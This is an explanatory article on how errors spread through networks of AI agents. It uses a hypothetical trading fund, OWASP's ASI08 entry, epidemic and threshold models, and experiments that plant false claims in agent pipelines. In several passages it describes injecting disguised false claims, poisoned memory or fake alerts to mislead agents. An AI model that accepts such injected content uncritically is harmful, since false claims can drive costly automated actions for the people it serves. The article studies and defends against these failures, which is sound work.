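# Cascading failures in networks of AI agents, and how the damage is contained

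## How one agent's error can become many

An AI agent is a large language model, a program that produces text, running in a loop with tools. The model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web browser or a brokerage account, observes the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, treats this loop as what distinguishes an agent from a model answering a single question.

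Errors can build up inside one agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a hallucination, a confident output that the facts or the agent's own inputs do not support, can lead to a wrong tool call, whose result then shapes the steps that follow. In an agent network, where one agent's output or action becomes another's input, the same thing happens between agents. A handoff, the point where one agent's output passes to the next, can happen through a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both agents read and write.

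In mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted ran many agents but seldom connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, which start several worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. But agents working for different people in one organisation may also interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, so a network can form without anyone designing it.

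The information one agent passes to another matters a good deal. In some of the customer-facing systems in the same report, a router agent forwards the whole original request to a single specialist agent, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. But if an agent passes on only its conclusion, the receiving agent has nothing to check it against.

This is also why it helps to separate errors of fact from errors of reasoning. If an agent reads a share price of $50.00 and reports $5.00, that is a factual hallucination, and anyone who looks up the price can catch it. If an agent reads that a company's profit fell by 10% and then rose by 10%, and concludes that profit is back where it started, that is a logic hallucination. Profit is actually 1% lower. Looking up the percentages won't reveal the mistake, because both are correct. Somebody has to redo the calculation, and a handoff that reads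 "profit has recovered" doesn't show that there was one. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes both hallucinations and logic errors as small upstream mistakes that can grow through a workflow.

### A misplaced decimal point

A hypothetical investment fund runs four agents in sequence. The data agent reads market data, the valuation agent estimates what each share is worth, the risk agent checks proposed purchases against the fund's limits, and the order agent places the orders. The fund allows no single purchase above $1 million.

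A share trades at $50.00, but the data agent records its price as $5.00. The valuation agent, working from the company's accounts, reasonably values the share at $52. It therefore treats the share as heavily underpriced and proposes buying as many as the limit permits. The risk agent multiplies 200,000 shares by $5.00, gets exactly $1 million, and approves. The order agent then buys the 200,000 shares at the market price, for a total of $10 million.

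Only the data agent made a mistake. Its $5.00 figure is the seed error, meaning the first error in a cascade. A cascade is a failure in which an error in one component causes errors or harmful actions in others. The purchase is a rogue action, meaning one outside the agent's authorised scope, although nobody attacked the fund and no agent pursued a goal of its own. The risk agent's arithmetic was correct, but it failed to catch the error because it relied on the $5.00 figure instead of checking it.

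Ordinary software checks would probably have let the $5.00 through, since it is a well-formed price. *Cascading failures in agentic AI*, a guide by the security vendor Adversa AI, makes the same point with "1000" and "100.00". It also describes a hypothetical payment chain in which a compliance agent approves a transfer ten times as large as the user requested. The agent checks that the amount in the original request is within the limit, but no agent compares that amount with the actual transfer.

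Correcting the original error may not stop the cascade. Suppose the data agent correctly reads the price as $50.00 the next day, but the fund's records still show a purchase price of $5.00. The records now show a false profit of $9 million, and if the fund raises its limits as profits grow, the agents will buy more. Adversa AI lists this persistence in memory among the ways a cascade grows, along with planning agents that launch dozens of parallel workers from one faulty plan, and feedback loops between agents.

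None of this was inevitable. Had the order agent named a maximum price of $5.10, the exchange would have left the order unfilled.

### One update, four agents

Now suppose that all four agents call the same language model, using a name that the provider can reassign to a newer version. The old version stopped and reported the gap when a figure was missing. One night the provider makes a silent update, which is a change to the model or its serving system that alters behaviour and is made without disclosing a version name and date. The new version fills gaps with plausible estimates without marking them as estimates.

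The next morning, the data agent makes up a price for a share that has not traded. The valuation agent makes up a debt figure for a different company, the risk agent makes up a volatility, and the order agent makes up the credit left in an account. All four fail at the same time because of a shared cause, not because one agent passed an error to another. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

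The two kinds of failure need different repairs. Restoring the correct price stops the decimal-point cascade, though it doesn't undo the orders already filled or the records already written. After the update, repairing one agent leaves the other three broken, and blocking the handoffs between them does nothing. An earlier study by Gradient Institute (2025), the research group behind the Australian report, listed "cascading reliability failures" and "monoculture collapse" as separate failure modes. Reid and colleagues point out that when an organisation runs many agents from one specification, the same flaw can appear in all of them. They see no analogue in a workforce of people who think independently.

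The two failures can also combine. Suppose the decimal point is misplaced on the morning after the update, and the file of closing prices is late. The risk agent normally compares each price with the previous day's close. Without the file, the old model would have stopped. The new one estimates yesterday's close from today's $5.00, finds no discrepancy, and approves the purchase. The update removed the check that would have caught the misplaced decimal point. It did not cause that error, though a different update might have done both.

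*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the research-archive edition of the Australian report, lists reliance on one model as a risk factor for cascades, because agents that share blind spots are less able to correct a wrong input. It adds that agents often lose track of the whole system's purpose, so errors pass along unchecked.

### The 77% sum

A popular calculation shows how the risk of failure grows with the number of steps. If an agent network needs five steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all five succeed is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Future AGI, a vendor of tools for testing agents, gives this example in its glossary. With ten steps, the chance of success drops to about 60%. The arithmetic is right, and it is fair to warn that a chain of good steps can be mediocre overall.

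The sum assumes that errors strike independently and that nothing corrects them, and neither assumption suits an agent network.

A shared cause of failure can make a chain of agents *more* reliable on average. If the five steps fail independently, the chain succeeds 77% of the time. If they always fail on the same occasions, it succeeds 95% of the time, and if they never do, 75%. But shared failures make checks much weaker. Suppose three agents review every order and each misses 5% of the bad ones. If their misses are independent, one bad order in 8,000 gets past all three. If they all run on one model and miss the same orders, one in 20 does, which is 400 times as many, even though each reviewer is individually just as accurate.

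Correcting errors along the way makes the chain more reliable. If a check at each handoff catches and repairs four errors in five, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the five-step chain succeeds 95% of the time. Only experiments can show how much correction real agents achieve. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* cites work in which a single root error spread through later decisions until the whole task failed. In that work, a debugging framework improved recovery by roughly a quarter, which is useful but well short of the four in five assumed here.

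The network's topology, meaning which agents feed which, also matters. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, argues that resilience depends on topology rather than on the accuracy of each agent. This seems too strong, because *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the reliability of single agents a central role in how often cascades occur. The two positions are compatible if accuracy determines how often an initial error occurs and topology determines how far it spreads.

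A simpler objection to the sum is that it counts failed runs but not how serious each failure is. A misspelt company name in a log and a $10 million purchase each count as one failure. Formulas for spread need at least one more quantity, the number of other agents each error reaches.

### OWASP's definition, and where a cascade begins

Security teams most readily cite the definition of a cascading failure from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks. Cascading failures are entry ASI08 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which it released on 9 December 2025 after working with more than 100 experts and practitioners (OWASP, 2025).

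*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by the co-lead of the list, quotes OWASP's summary of the entry, in which a single accident or attack "propagates across interlinked agents, amplifying harm through chained autonomous actions". In his example from computer defence, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for the start of a coordinated attack. Other defence agents trust the alert and run their automated procedures, which shut down machines and cut off parts of the network. The organisation suffers an outage even though there was no attack.

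The deck explains the mechanism less carefully. Its explanation under ASI08 repeats its explanation of memory poisoning almost word for word, and mentions only attackers who plant false content. The example is a better guide because Sotiropoulos allows for either a hallucination or an injected alert.

The fault that starts a cascade usually has its own category. A poisoned memory falls under ASI06 and a tampered tool under ASI04, whether or not the fault spreads. ASI08 covers how a fault spreads and grows. Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson for developers, makes the same distinction. According to Adversa AI, OWASP says the ASI08 entry concerns "propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin".

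Two sources give working rules for identifying a cascade. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, applies the code ASI08 when a fault spreads beyond its origin across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet. An incident can have one code for its original error and another for its spread, and 350 of the 451 records within the code list's scope have more than one. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure. The auditor starts from a message between two agents, traces the fault back through the logs to where it first entered, then follows it forward through every later handoff. The case counts as a cascade only if the same faulty content spread beyond a single agent and continued to misdirect the work.

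In the invented fund, the auditor would trace the $5.00 figure from the data agent to the order agent and find a cascade. On the morning after the silent update, the auditor would find four separate starting points and no error passing between agents. The registry's rule is looser, and its word "fleet" might cover the update. But its rule for supply-chain failures applies only if the changed component is hostile, compromised or tampered with, and an honest provider's update is none of these. Because the registry was written for security work, it has no obvious place for an unintended common-mode failure.

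The definition also does not establish how often cascades happen. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say that its risks are not theoretical. They cite a named incident or demonstrated exploit for six of the ten entries, but not for cascading failures.

### Blast radius

The "blast radius" of an explosive is the distance within which its detonation does damage. Software engineers borrowed the term for outages and security breaches. In an agent network, it means the systems, data, money and people that one failure can affect before someone or something stops it.

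Security vendors often measure an agent's exposure by its permissions. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, for example, defines exposure as every credential, tool and programming interface that the agent can reach. That is a sensible starting point for one agent, but it underestimates the exposure in a network. The fund's data agent has no brokerage account and no authority to buy anything, so a list of its permissions would make it look harmless. Yet the order agent acted on its mistake and spent $10 million. An accurate estimate has to include whatever the agents downstream can reach.

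Containment also depends on which limits hold when the information is wrong. The fund's $1 million cap did not hold, because the agent enforcing it relied on the data agent's price. The actual limit was the cash in the account, or whatever the broker would lend against it. Sotiropoulos lists rate limits and the separation of agents into segments among "blast-radius controls". Such limits can work even if no agent notices that something is wrong. This matters because, as Reid and colleagues warn, a failure can spread through a network of agents faster than a person can intervene.

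## Mathematical models of how errors spread

Unlike the 77% calculation, epidemic models include the number of agents that an error reaches. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts such a model to networks of language-model agents. The model follows a single false statement, such as one that gives the wrong version of a software package a program needs, and estimates the share of agents that rely on it after each round of messages. An agent counts as having adopted the statement if its output implies the statement or its conclusion depends on it. An agent that quotes the statement to reject it does not count.

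### The growth condition

Each agent i has an adoption probability, sᵢ(t), the chance that it relies on the error in round t. The coverage, S(t), is the average of these probabilities over all agents.

Two probabilities determine what happens between rounds. The transmission rate, β, is the chance that a downstream agent adopts the error from an upstream agent in one round. The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an agent drops the error through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check.

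Take an agent that reads two others. The first infects it only if that agent holds the error and the transmission succeeds, which has probability β·s₁. It therefore fails to do so with probability 1 − β·s₁. If the two attempts are independent, both fail with probability (1 − β·s₁)(1 − β·s₂), and the rest of the time at least one succeeds. For any number of upstream agents j, the chance of catching the error is

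fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β·sⱼ(t))

where ∏ⱼ means multiplying together the brackets for all the upstream agents. This is the product-form infection function. An agent can hold the error in the next round either because it already had it and kept it, or because it didn't and caught it:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·fᵢ(t)

Early in a cascade all these probabilities are small. Multiplying two of them gives something negligible, so fᵢ is roughly β times the sum of the upstream probabilities, and the factor (1 − sᵢ) is close to 1. What remains is a linear rule. Its long-run growth depends on who reads whom, through a number called the spectral radius, ρ(A). Here A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 everywhere else, and ρ(A) is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If every agent reads k others, ρ(A) is simply k. The error then grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + β·ρ(A)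 per round, which is more than 1 when

β·ρ(A) > δ

A network of six agents that all read one another has ρ = 5. For a fully connected network, Xie and colleagues obtained β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 by fitting the model to an experiment with five agents. If those values carry over to six agents, β·ρ is 1.85, far above δ, and the growth factor is 2.825. If one agent starts with the error, the full formula gives an expected 2.8 agents holding it after one round, 4.8 after two and 5.7 after three, and coverage levels off at about 97%. The linear rule would give 8.0 agents after two rounds, which is more than the network contains. The early phase that the condition describes ends almost immediately in a network this small.

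At these values, correction after the fact has trouble keeping up with the spread. Since δ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so no recovery rate could offset 1.85. Even if agents dropped the error after every round, they would at first adopt it from one another faster than they lost it. To stop the growth, an engineer would have to make the agents adopt fewer claims or read output from fewer other agents.

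### Why a chain can fail without growth

The condition can miss damage when agents work in sequence. In the invented fund, each of the four agents reads only the output of the one before it, so an error can take at most three steps. The spectral radius of any such one-way chain is zero, which makes β·ρ zero however credulous the agents are. The condition therefore predicts no amplification, even though the fund's order agent spent $10 million.

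Something similar happened in the fitting experiment. Xie and colleagues specify which agent reads which, and in their chain each agent after the first reads only the one before it. The spectral radii below follow from those specifications, and the other values are either theirs or derived from theirs.

| Network of five agents | ρ(A) | β | δ | β·ρ(A) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hub exchanging messages with four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
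| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Every agent reads every other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |

By the condition the chain should be safe, because 0 is less than 0.005. It ended at 92% coverage.

The mathematics is consistent, but the condition describes feedback, where an error returns to agents that have already passed it on, and a chain can fail without feedback. If each of the four handoffs passes the error along 92% of the time, a single pass infects 85% of the agents on average, and repeated rounds push that higher. But each round can extend the chain of infected agents by at most one, and once the first agent drops the error, no other agent can pass it back. In the fully connected network, the number of infected agents can more than double in a round, and an agent that corrects itself receives the error again from the other four.

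The spectral radius helps predict whether an error can sustain itself. It is a poor measure of the damage an error does as it passes through a pipeline, which matters more when the pipeline ends in an irreversible action such as a stock purchase. For a chain of agents, it is more useful to calculate the chance that an error survives every handoff. If an error has a 92% chance of surviving each of four handoffs, it has a 72% chance of surviving all of them.

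If the fund's purchase records feed into the next day's decisions, that single link back turns its four agents into a ring and raises ρ from 0 to 1. The condition becomes β > δ, which the fitted chain values easily satisfy. But adding loops did not always increase infection. Xie and colleagues also tried a chain in which each neighbouring pair had a 30% chance of a link back. Such a chain has at least one loop about three times in four, yet final coverage was 82%, lower than in the strictly one-way chain.

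The close fit between the model and the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because each curve had only four points and the model had two adjustable numbers. The "error" was a meaningless random codeword, and an agent counted as infected when it repeated the codeword exactly. Agents have no reason to doubt a codeword, so recovery rates near zero are unsurprising. The fit also gave every agent the same starting probability, the observed first-round average, and so ignored where the codeword entered. When the researchers fitted the model to records of agents handling meaningful false claims, the typical gap between the model and the data grew from between 3 and 7 percentage points to about 17. They call the condition a heuristic and do not offer it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

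### Six frameworks and one outdated notice

For their main experiment, Xie and colleagues built teams of three or four agents in six popular software frameworks. The LangChain and MetaGPT teams ran as chains, the LangGraph and CrewAI teams had a manager directing workers, and in the AutoGen and CAMEL teams all agents read a shared conversation. Every team included a reviewer. The error they introduced was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved.

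In five of the six frameworks, all the agents ended up relying on the notice in every run. In LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did, with wide variation between runs. Like the fund's risk agent, the reviewers did not reliably stop the spread.

The position of the seed made a large difference. In the two frameworks with a manager, a notice given to the manager led to 100% infection, while one given to a worker led to 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. One infected worker in a team of four would already be 25%, so if these figures count agents the way coverage does, in many runs the notice did not take hold even in the worker that received it. LangGraph's manager calls on one worker at a time, and a worker it never calls cannot mislead the others. In both frameworks, most of the checking effort is therefore best spent on the manager.

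A third test varied the timing of a correction. When the researchers intervened at step 2, the error had contaminated 1.0 round of work on average, against 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This shows that waiting leaves more to clean up. It does not establish that errors grow more resistant to correction, as the researchers suggest, because the measure counts the faulty material produced before the intervention, which would grow with time even if a late correction worked perfectly.

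The 100% figures are a poor estimate of how often a stray false claim, such as an ordinary hallucination, will start a cascade. Xie and colleagues wrote the notice into the first agent's system instructions, which a developer gives a model and which the model usually treats as authoritative. (In the manager-and-worker comparison, they put it in the instructions of whichever agent they had chosen.) The first agent was therefore almost certain to adopt the claim and had little reason to drop it later. Everything after that happened through normal messages, so the experiment is a fair test of whether other agents accept what a committed agent tells them.

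In a separate set of tests, the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it affected the final product. When the claim was stated plainly, it did so in under 12% of runs, except with MetaGPT on mathematical problems, where the rate was 46.7%. When the claim was worded to look like a legitimate part of the job, it affected the product in more than three quarters of runs on every framework except CrewAI, where the rate ranged from about 32% to 52%. The tasks and the measure differ from those of the notice experiment, so authority alone does not explain the gap between 12% here and 100% in that experiment. Even so, how a claim enters the network and how it is presented seem to matter at least as much as the network's shape. CrewAI and LangGraph have the same shape, but their results differed widely.

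A hallucination probably falls somewhere in between. The agent that produces it states it confidently as its own claim, as the fund's data agent did with its $5.00, so the next agent sees much the same thing as in the notice experiment. But unlike in that experiment, nothing in the first agent's instructions compels it to repeat the mistake.

### Checking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues propose a defence that checks messages between agents without changing the links between them. Software splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims already confirmed. It lets supported claims through and returns contradicted ones to the sender with the evidence. It has three settings for claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The fastest passes them on with a warning label, the middle one verifies those from influential agents such as managers,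 and the strictest verifies them all.

Across three frameworks and three kinds of inserted message, an average of 89% of runs at the fastest setting ended without the false claim in the final product, compared with 93% and 94% at the other two settings. When agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them, the figure was 32%. Some results in LangGraph, however, were well below the averages for the three settings. With one kind of disguised claim, only 58.3% of runs at the fastest setting ended without the claim in the final product. With another, the figure was 76.7% at all three settings.

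Strict checking used about 57,600 tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for) per successful run, compared with 12,700 for self-review, and took 218 seconds instead of 92. Two other defences were faster and kept the false claim out of the final product in 79% and 76% of runs, but largely by breaking the workflow. Only 11% and 16% of their runs produced a usable product without the false claim, compared with at least 88% for the claim checker.

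The researchers also switched off parts of the checker one at a time. When it could detect false claims but not block them, only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, about the same as the 2.2% with no defence, and the checker still used nearly 35,000 tokens.

In a fully connected AutoGen team, the checker's strict setting cut the fitted β from 0.26 to 0.05 and final coverage from 76% to 8%. The design was also meant to raise δ, the recovery rate, but its fitted value fell from 0.10 to zero. With δ at zero, any positive β satisfies the growth condition, so in the model the error still spreads, though at 15% per round instead of 68%. The runs ended before that could matter, but it might matter for a team that works for hundreds of rounds. With so few data points, however, the split between β and δ is too uncertain to rely on.

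The checker could also consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built for the purpose, which a company may not have. GPT-4o-mini both split the messages into claims and judged the doubtful ones, so any kind of error that it tends to miss could get past every checkpoint in the network.

### Thresholds and networks that need each other

The product formula treats each upstream agent as a separate chance of infection and gives no influence to agents that disagree with the error. In an older model, from *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), agents adopt a new state only when a certain fraction of their neighbours have done so. Neighbours that have not adopted the state therefore count against its adoption.

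Suppose an agent reads five others and has a threshold of one half. If one of the five is wrong, the agent ignores the error in Watts's model but has a 37% chance of infection under the product formula with β = 0.37. If three are wrong, the agent is certain to adopt the error in Watts's model, and the product formula gives a 75% chance. Reading additional correct agents protects the agent only in Watts's model, because the product formula depends only on how many agents are wrong.

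Nobody has settled which is closer to how language models behave, but the fitted values hint that each message counts for less when an agent reads more of them, as Watts assumed. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, β was 0.92 in the chain, where an agent reads one other agent, and 0.37 in the fully connected network, where it reads four. If β were a fixed trait of the agent, it should not have changed so much.

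His model also explains why a good track record can mislead. A large cascade needs agents that a single neighbour can tip, and enough of them linked together to span the network. Errors cannot travel far if there are too few links. When agents have very many links, each neighbour has little influence, so nearly every error dies out, but a rare one still spreads through almost the whole network. Watts calls such systems "robust yet fragile". The errors that set off these rare large cascades can look exactly like the thousands that died out.

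*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models two networks that depend on each other. Its example is the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003, in which power stations and the communication network that controlled them caused each other to fail. In the model, a node needs a working partner in the other network and a connection to the main body of its own. Removing some nodes disables their partners, which cuts off more nodes, and the partners of those nodes then fail too.

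Two linked random networks of this kind collapse when the fraction of surviving nodes falls below 2.4554 divided by the average number of links per node. In the 2009 preprint, Buldyrev and colleagues compare this with a single random network, where the threshold is 1 divided by that average. With an average of four links per node, a single network holds together until 75% of its nodes have failed, while the linked pair collapses suddenly at 39%. Highly connected hubs make a single network sturdier against random failures, but they can make the pair more fragile because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner.

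The result applies most directly to outages, for instance when agents need a cloud service that relies on other agents for repairs. It applies less well to hallucinations, because an agent with a wrong premise keeps producing answers instead of shutting down like a failed power station.

### Votes among agents that make the same mistakes

In all these models, errors travel along links, but a common-mode failure can affect several agents without any links between them. The usual remedy is redundancy, which means asking several agents and taking a vote. This helps less if the agents fail on the same occasions, as with the three order reviewers described earlier.

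Suppose each agent is wrong 10% of the time about whether to approve an order, and the majority decides. In the middle row of the table, half of each agent's errors come from a cause that misleads all the agents at once, and the other half arise independently.

| Source of the errors | Wrong votes, 3 agents | Wrong votes, 9 agents |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| Half from a shared cause | 5.8% | 5.0% |
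| All from a shared cause | 10% | 10% |

If agents make errors independently, increasing their number from three to nine makes a majority vote about thirty times more reliable. If half the errors have a shared cause, the extra agents barely help, because that cause affects 5% of cases and adding voters can't correct the errors it produces.

Agents that run on the same model can be expected to share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different models do too, using two public collections of multiple-choice answers. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, it compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions. The wrong answers matched 60% of the time, against one third if the models had guessed at random among the wrong options. On a leaderboard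 run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it compared 349 models on about 12,000 questions, most of which had ten options. The wrong answers matched 42.3% of the time, against 12.7% for random guessing.

When three agents vote, two wrong agents can outvote the third only if they give the same wrong answer. For example, suppose each agent is wrong 10% of the time on questions with four options, and whether one agent errs is independent of whether the others do. If two wrong answers match a third of the time, a wrong answer wins about 1.0% of votes, and if they match 60% of the time, it wins about 1.7%. The additional wrong results come from votes that would otherwise have split three ways, which would have alerted someone to a problem.

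Using models from different companies gave only limited protection against shared errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that, when two models were both wrong, sharing a developer made them give the same answer 2.2 percentage points more often on Helm and 6.6 points more often on Hugging Face, with accuracy held constant. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in a model's accuracy had over twice the effect of a shared developer, but on Hugging Face a shared developer had the larger effect. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

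Faulty questions account for some of the agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, and all 37 failed 160 of them. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and in six of those the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such questions are too rare to explain a 60% match, but when nearly all models disagree with the key, they are sometimes right.

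The match rate also leaves out how often two models are wrong at the same time. A more recent measure covers both by taking the answer pairs in which at least one model is wrong and calculating the share in which both give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports values from 2.1% to 46.5% across four pairs of models tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Four pairs are too few to show what is typical, but they do show that using two different models can give very different amounts of protection. A company would have to test its own pair on its own tasks to find out how much protection it has.

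### Where a second model helps

Using a different model for one of three voting agents may not reduce errors. If the other two agents share a model and always agree, they outvote the third, and the error rate stays at 10%. The different model becomes useful if any disagreement sends the order to a person. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, both approve a bad order or both reject a good one in 1% of cases. They disagree in another 18%, so a person has to review that share of orders. If half the errors have a shared cause, both models are wrong in 5.3% of cases instead of 1%.

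The same problem arises when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Using a stronger model as the judge therefore does not remove the shared errors, and a company that wants to know how good its agents are still needs some answers verified by other means.

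Switching models does not protect against a wrong input. Three models from three companies would all have approved the fund's order if given the same wrong price. Checking the price against a second source would have caught the mistake, even if the same model had read both.

The clearest benefit of using models from different providers is protection against an unannounced update. If the fund's data agent and risk agent had run on such models, one of them would still have stopped at missing figures after the other's provider made its overnight change. This protection works even if the two models share the same blind spots, as long as they don't change in the same way on the same night.

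## Experiments that put errors into agent networks

The models in the previous section depend on how readily agents adopt errors and how often they drop them. Experimenters can measure both by planting an error in a working network and following it from agent to agent. Their results seem to conflict. In one financial pipeline, wrong figures became harder to find as more agents handled them. In another set of chains, each agent's answer scored lower for hallucination than the one before. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what each agent could see, what its job was and how the researchers scored the results.

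### Wrong figures in a financial pipeline

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents that resembles the invented fund. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst agent computes changes and ratios, a writer agent turns these into a short report, and a reviewer agent checks that the report doesn't contradict itself. Each later agent sees only the text from the agent before it, so the reviewer can't check the report against the filings.

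The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company filings with known answers. Of these questions, 140 suited the test. After the researcher agent finished, a script altered two or three figures per question, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 points. Singh and Pawar then used two detectors to search each agent's output for the altered figures. One was GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the filings. The other was a simple program that compared numbers with the correct answers, the supporting passages and the researcher agent's original text.

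| Output checked | GPT-4o auditor | Number-matching program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The paper's example shows the reason for the decline. Boeing's costs were $63.1 billion, but the researcher agent reports $71.2 billion, which anyone with the filing can catch. The analyst agent uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose 8.3%, and the writer agent blames the rise on supply chains. The 8.3% isn't in the filing, so a checker has to redo the calculation, and by then the figure also has a plausible explanation attached.

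Neither detector flagged 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final reports. Singh and Pawar may be overcounting when they describe all 82 as surviving undetected, because a figure that the writer agent leaves out also goes unflagged. The 23.7% is therefore an upper limit on the hidden errors. In a later experiment without any checks, about 39% of the altered figures dropped out before the final report.

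To see whether a better auditor would help, Singh and Pawar gave the researcher agent's output to four other models, which caught between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B) of the errors. The models did well on altered percentages, which often looked absurd. They did worse on dollar amounts, because costs of $71.2 billion are about as plausible as $63.1 billion, and an auditor can't work out which is right by general reasoning. Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling, but it applies only to auditors that can't open the filing.

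### Three checks against one

In their main comparison, Singh and Pawar ran the same four roles on Gemini 2.5 Flash in three versions. With no checks, the altered figures survived in 60.7% of cases. When a number-matching program checked the finished report, they survived in 58.4%. When the program ran at each of the three handoffs and attached a note listing the figures for the next agent to correct, they survived in 16.2%. With checks at every handoff, 68.6% of reports contained none of the altered figures, compared with 20.0% with the single final check.

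Singh and Pawar's final check could only flag errors, and no agent came after it to correct them. The check couldn't change the report, so 60.7% and 58.4% are in effect results from two runs of the same unchecked pipeline. Xie and colleagues got a similar result when they let their claim checker detect false claims but not block them. This weakens the evidence for Singh and Pawar's conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

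A fairer test would have let the final check send a faulty report back for correction. That might have worked fairly well, since the number-matching program in the first experiment still flagged 67.1% of the errors in finished reports. The comparison is good evidence that early checks work when agents act on them, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from checking early.

The handoff checks added about 0.9 seconds per run, and only one of their 266 interventions rejected a correct value. But the reports averaged 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency, against 4.44 with the final check. In 87 of the 266 cases, a later agent removed the wrong figure without adding the correct one, which left a gap in the report.

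The checks also needed a correct value to compare each figure with, and they ignored differences of up to 2%. When the script altered a dollar amount, it changed it by at least 15%, so the experiment provides little evidence about small errors.

### Why 10.6% and 23.7% differ

Singh and Pawar turned the results of the handoff checks into a formula. The three checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. Multiplying these gives

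0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

This is the predicted survival rate in the pipeline with three checks, where the measured rate was 16.2%. The 23.7% comes from the first experiment, which used a different model, had no checks at the handoffs, and counted the errors that neither detector flagged. The two figures estimate different things, so they need not match.

The formula assumes that each check catches errors independently of the others. If that were true, the three checks together should have caught 89.4% of the errors. They caught 76.9%, barely more than the 75.4% that the first check caught alone, because the later checks mostly flagged the same figures again. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between 10.6% and 16.2% to reformatted and rounded numbers, but this overlap is enough to make the formula unreliable.

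The 89.3% is also easy to misread because the researchers divided the errors caught at each handoff by the original 346, many of which were no longer in the text. They take the figure to mean that errors are almost impossible to recover once the writer agent has put them into prose. The last column below instead divides by the errors still present, assuming that a check flags only those.

| Output checked | Errors still present | Caught, out of all 346 | Caught, out of those present |
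|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

Detection still gets harder, but the third check caught over two fifths of the errors that remained.

Singh and Pawar recommend checking the first handoff above all, because that check found nearly everything the three checks found together. Yet 70.2% of the altered figures were still in the analyst agent's output after the first check had flagged most of them. After the second check, only 24.6% were left in the writer agent's output. Without checks, the share fell from 92.2% in the analyst's output to 65.9% in the writer's. Repeating the warning probably caused much of the larger drop, even though the second check found few new errors. Nobody tested the first check alone, so what it achieves without the others is unknown.

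### Chains in which hallucination fell

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues got the opposite result in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026). They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three on ten general topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, which they measured separately, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

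These results are for mistakes the models made on their own. Jamshidi and colleagues also list experiments on chains with planted errors but report no results for them.

To score an answer, software splits it into single claims and compares each claim with a list of reference facts. It adds a penalty for resembling known kinds of hallucination, and a language model also assesses the claim. The answer's score is the average over its claims. A score of 0.422 does not mean that 42% of the claims are false. Even a claim that matches a reference fact exactly can score above zero, because the penalty never quite reaches zero.

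Because the score is an average across claims, an agent can improve it by deleting false claims without correcting any. Suppose an answer has ten claims, four false and six true. Each false claim scores 1 and, for simplicity, each true claim scores 0, so the answer scores 0.4. If the next agent deletes two of the false claims and corrects nothing, the score drops to 2/8, or 0.25.

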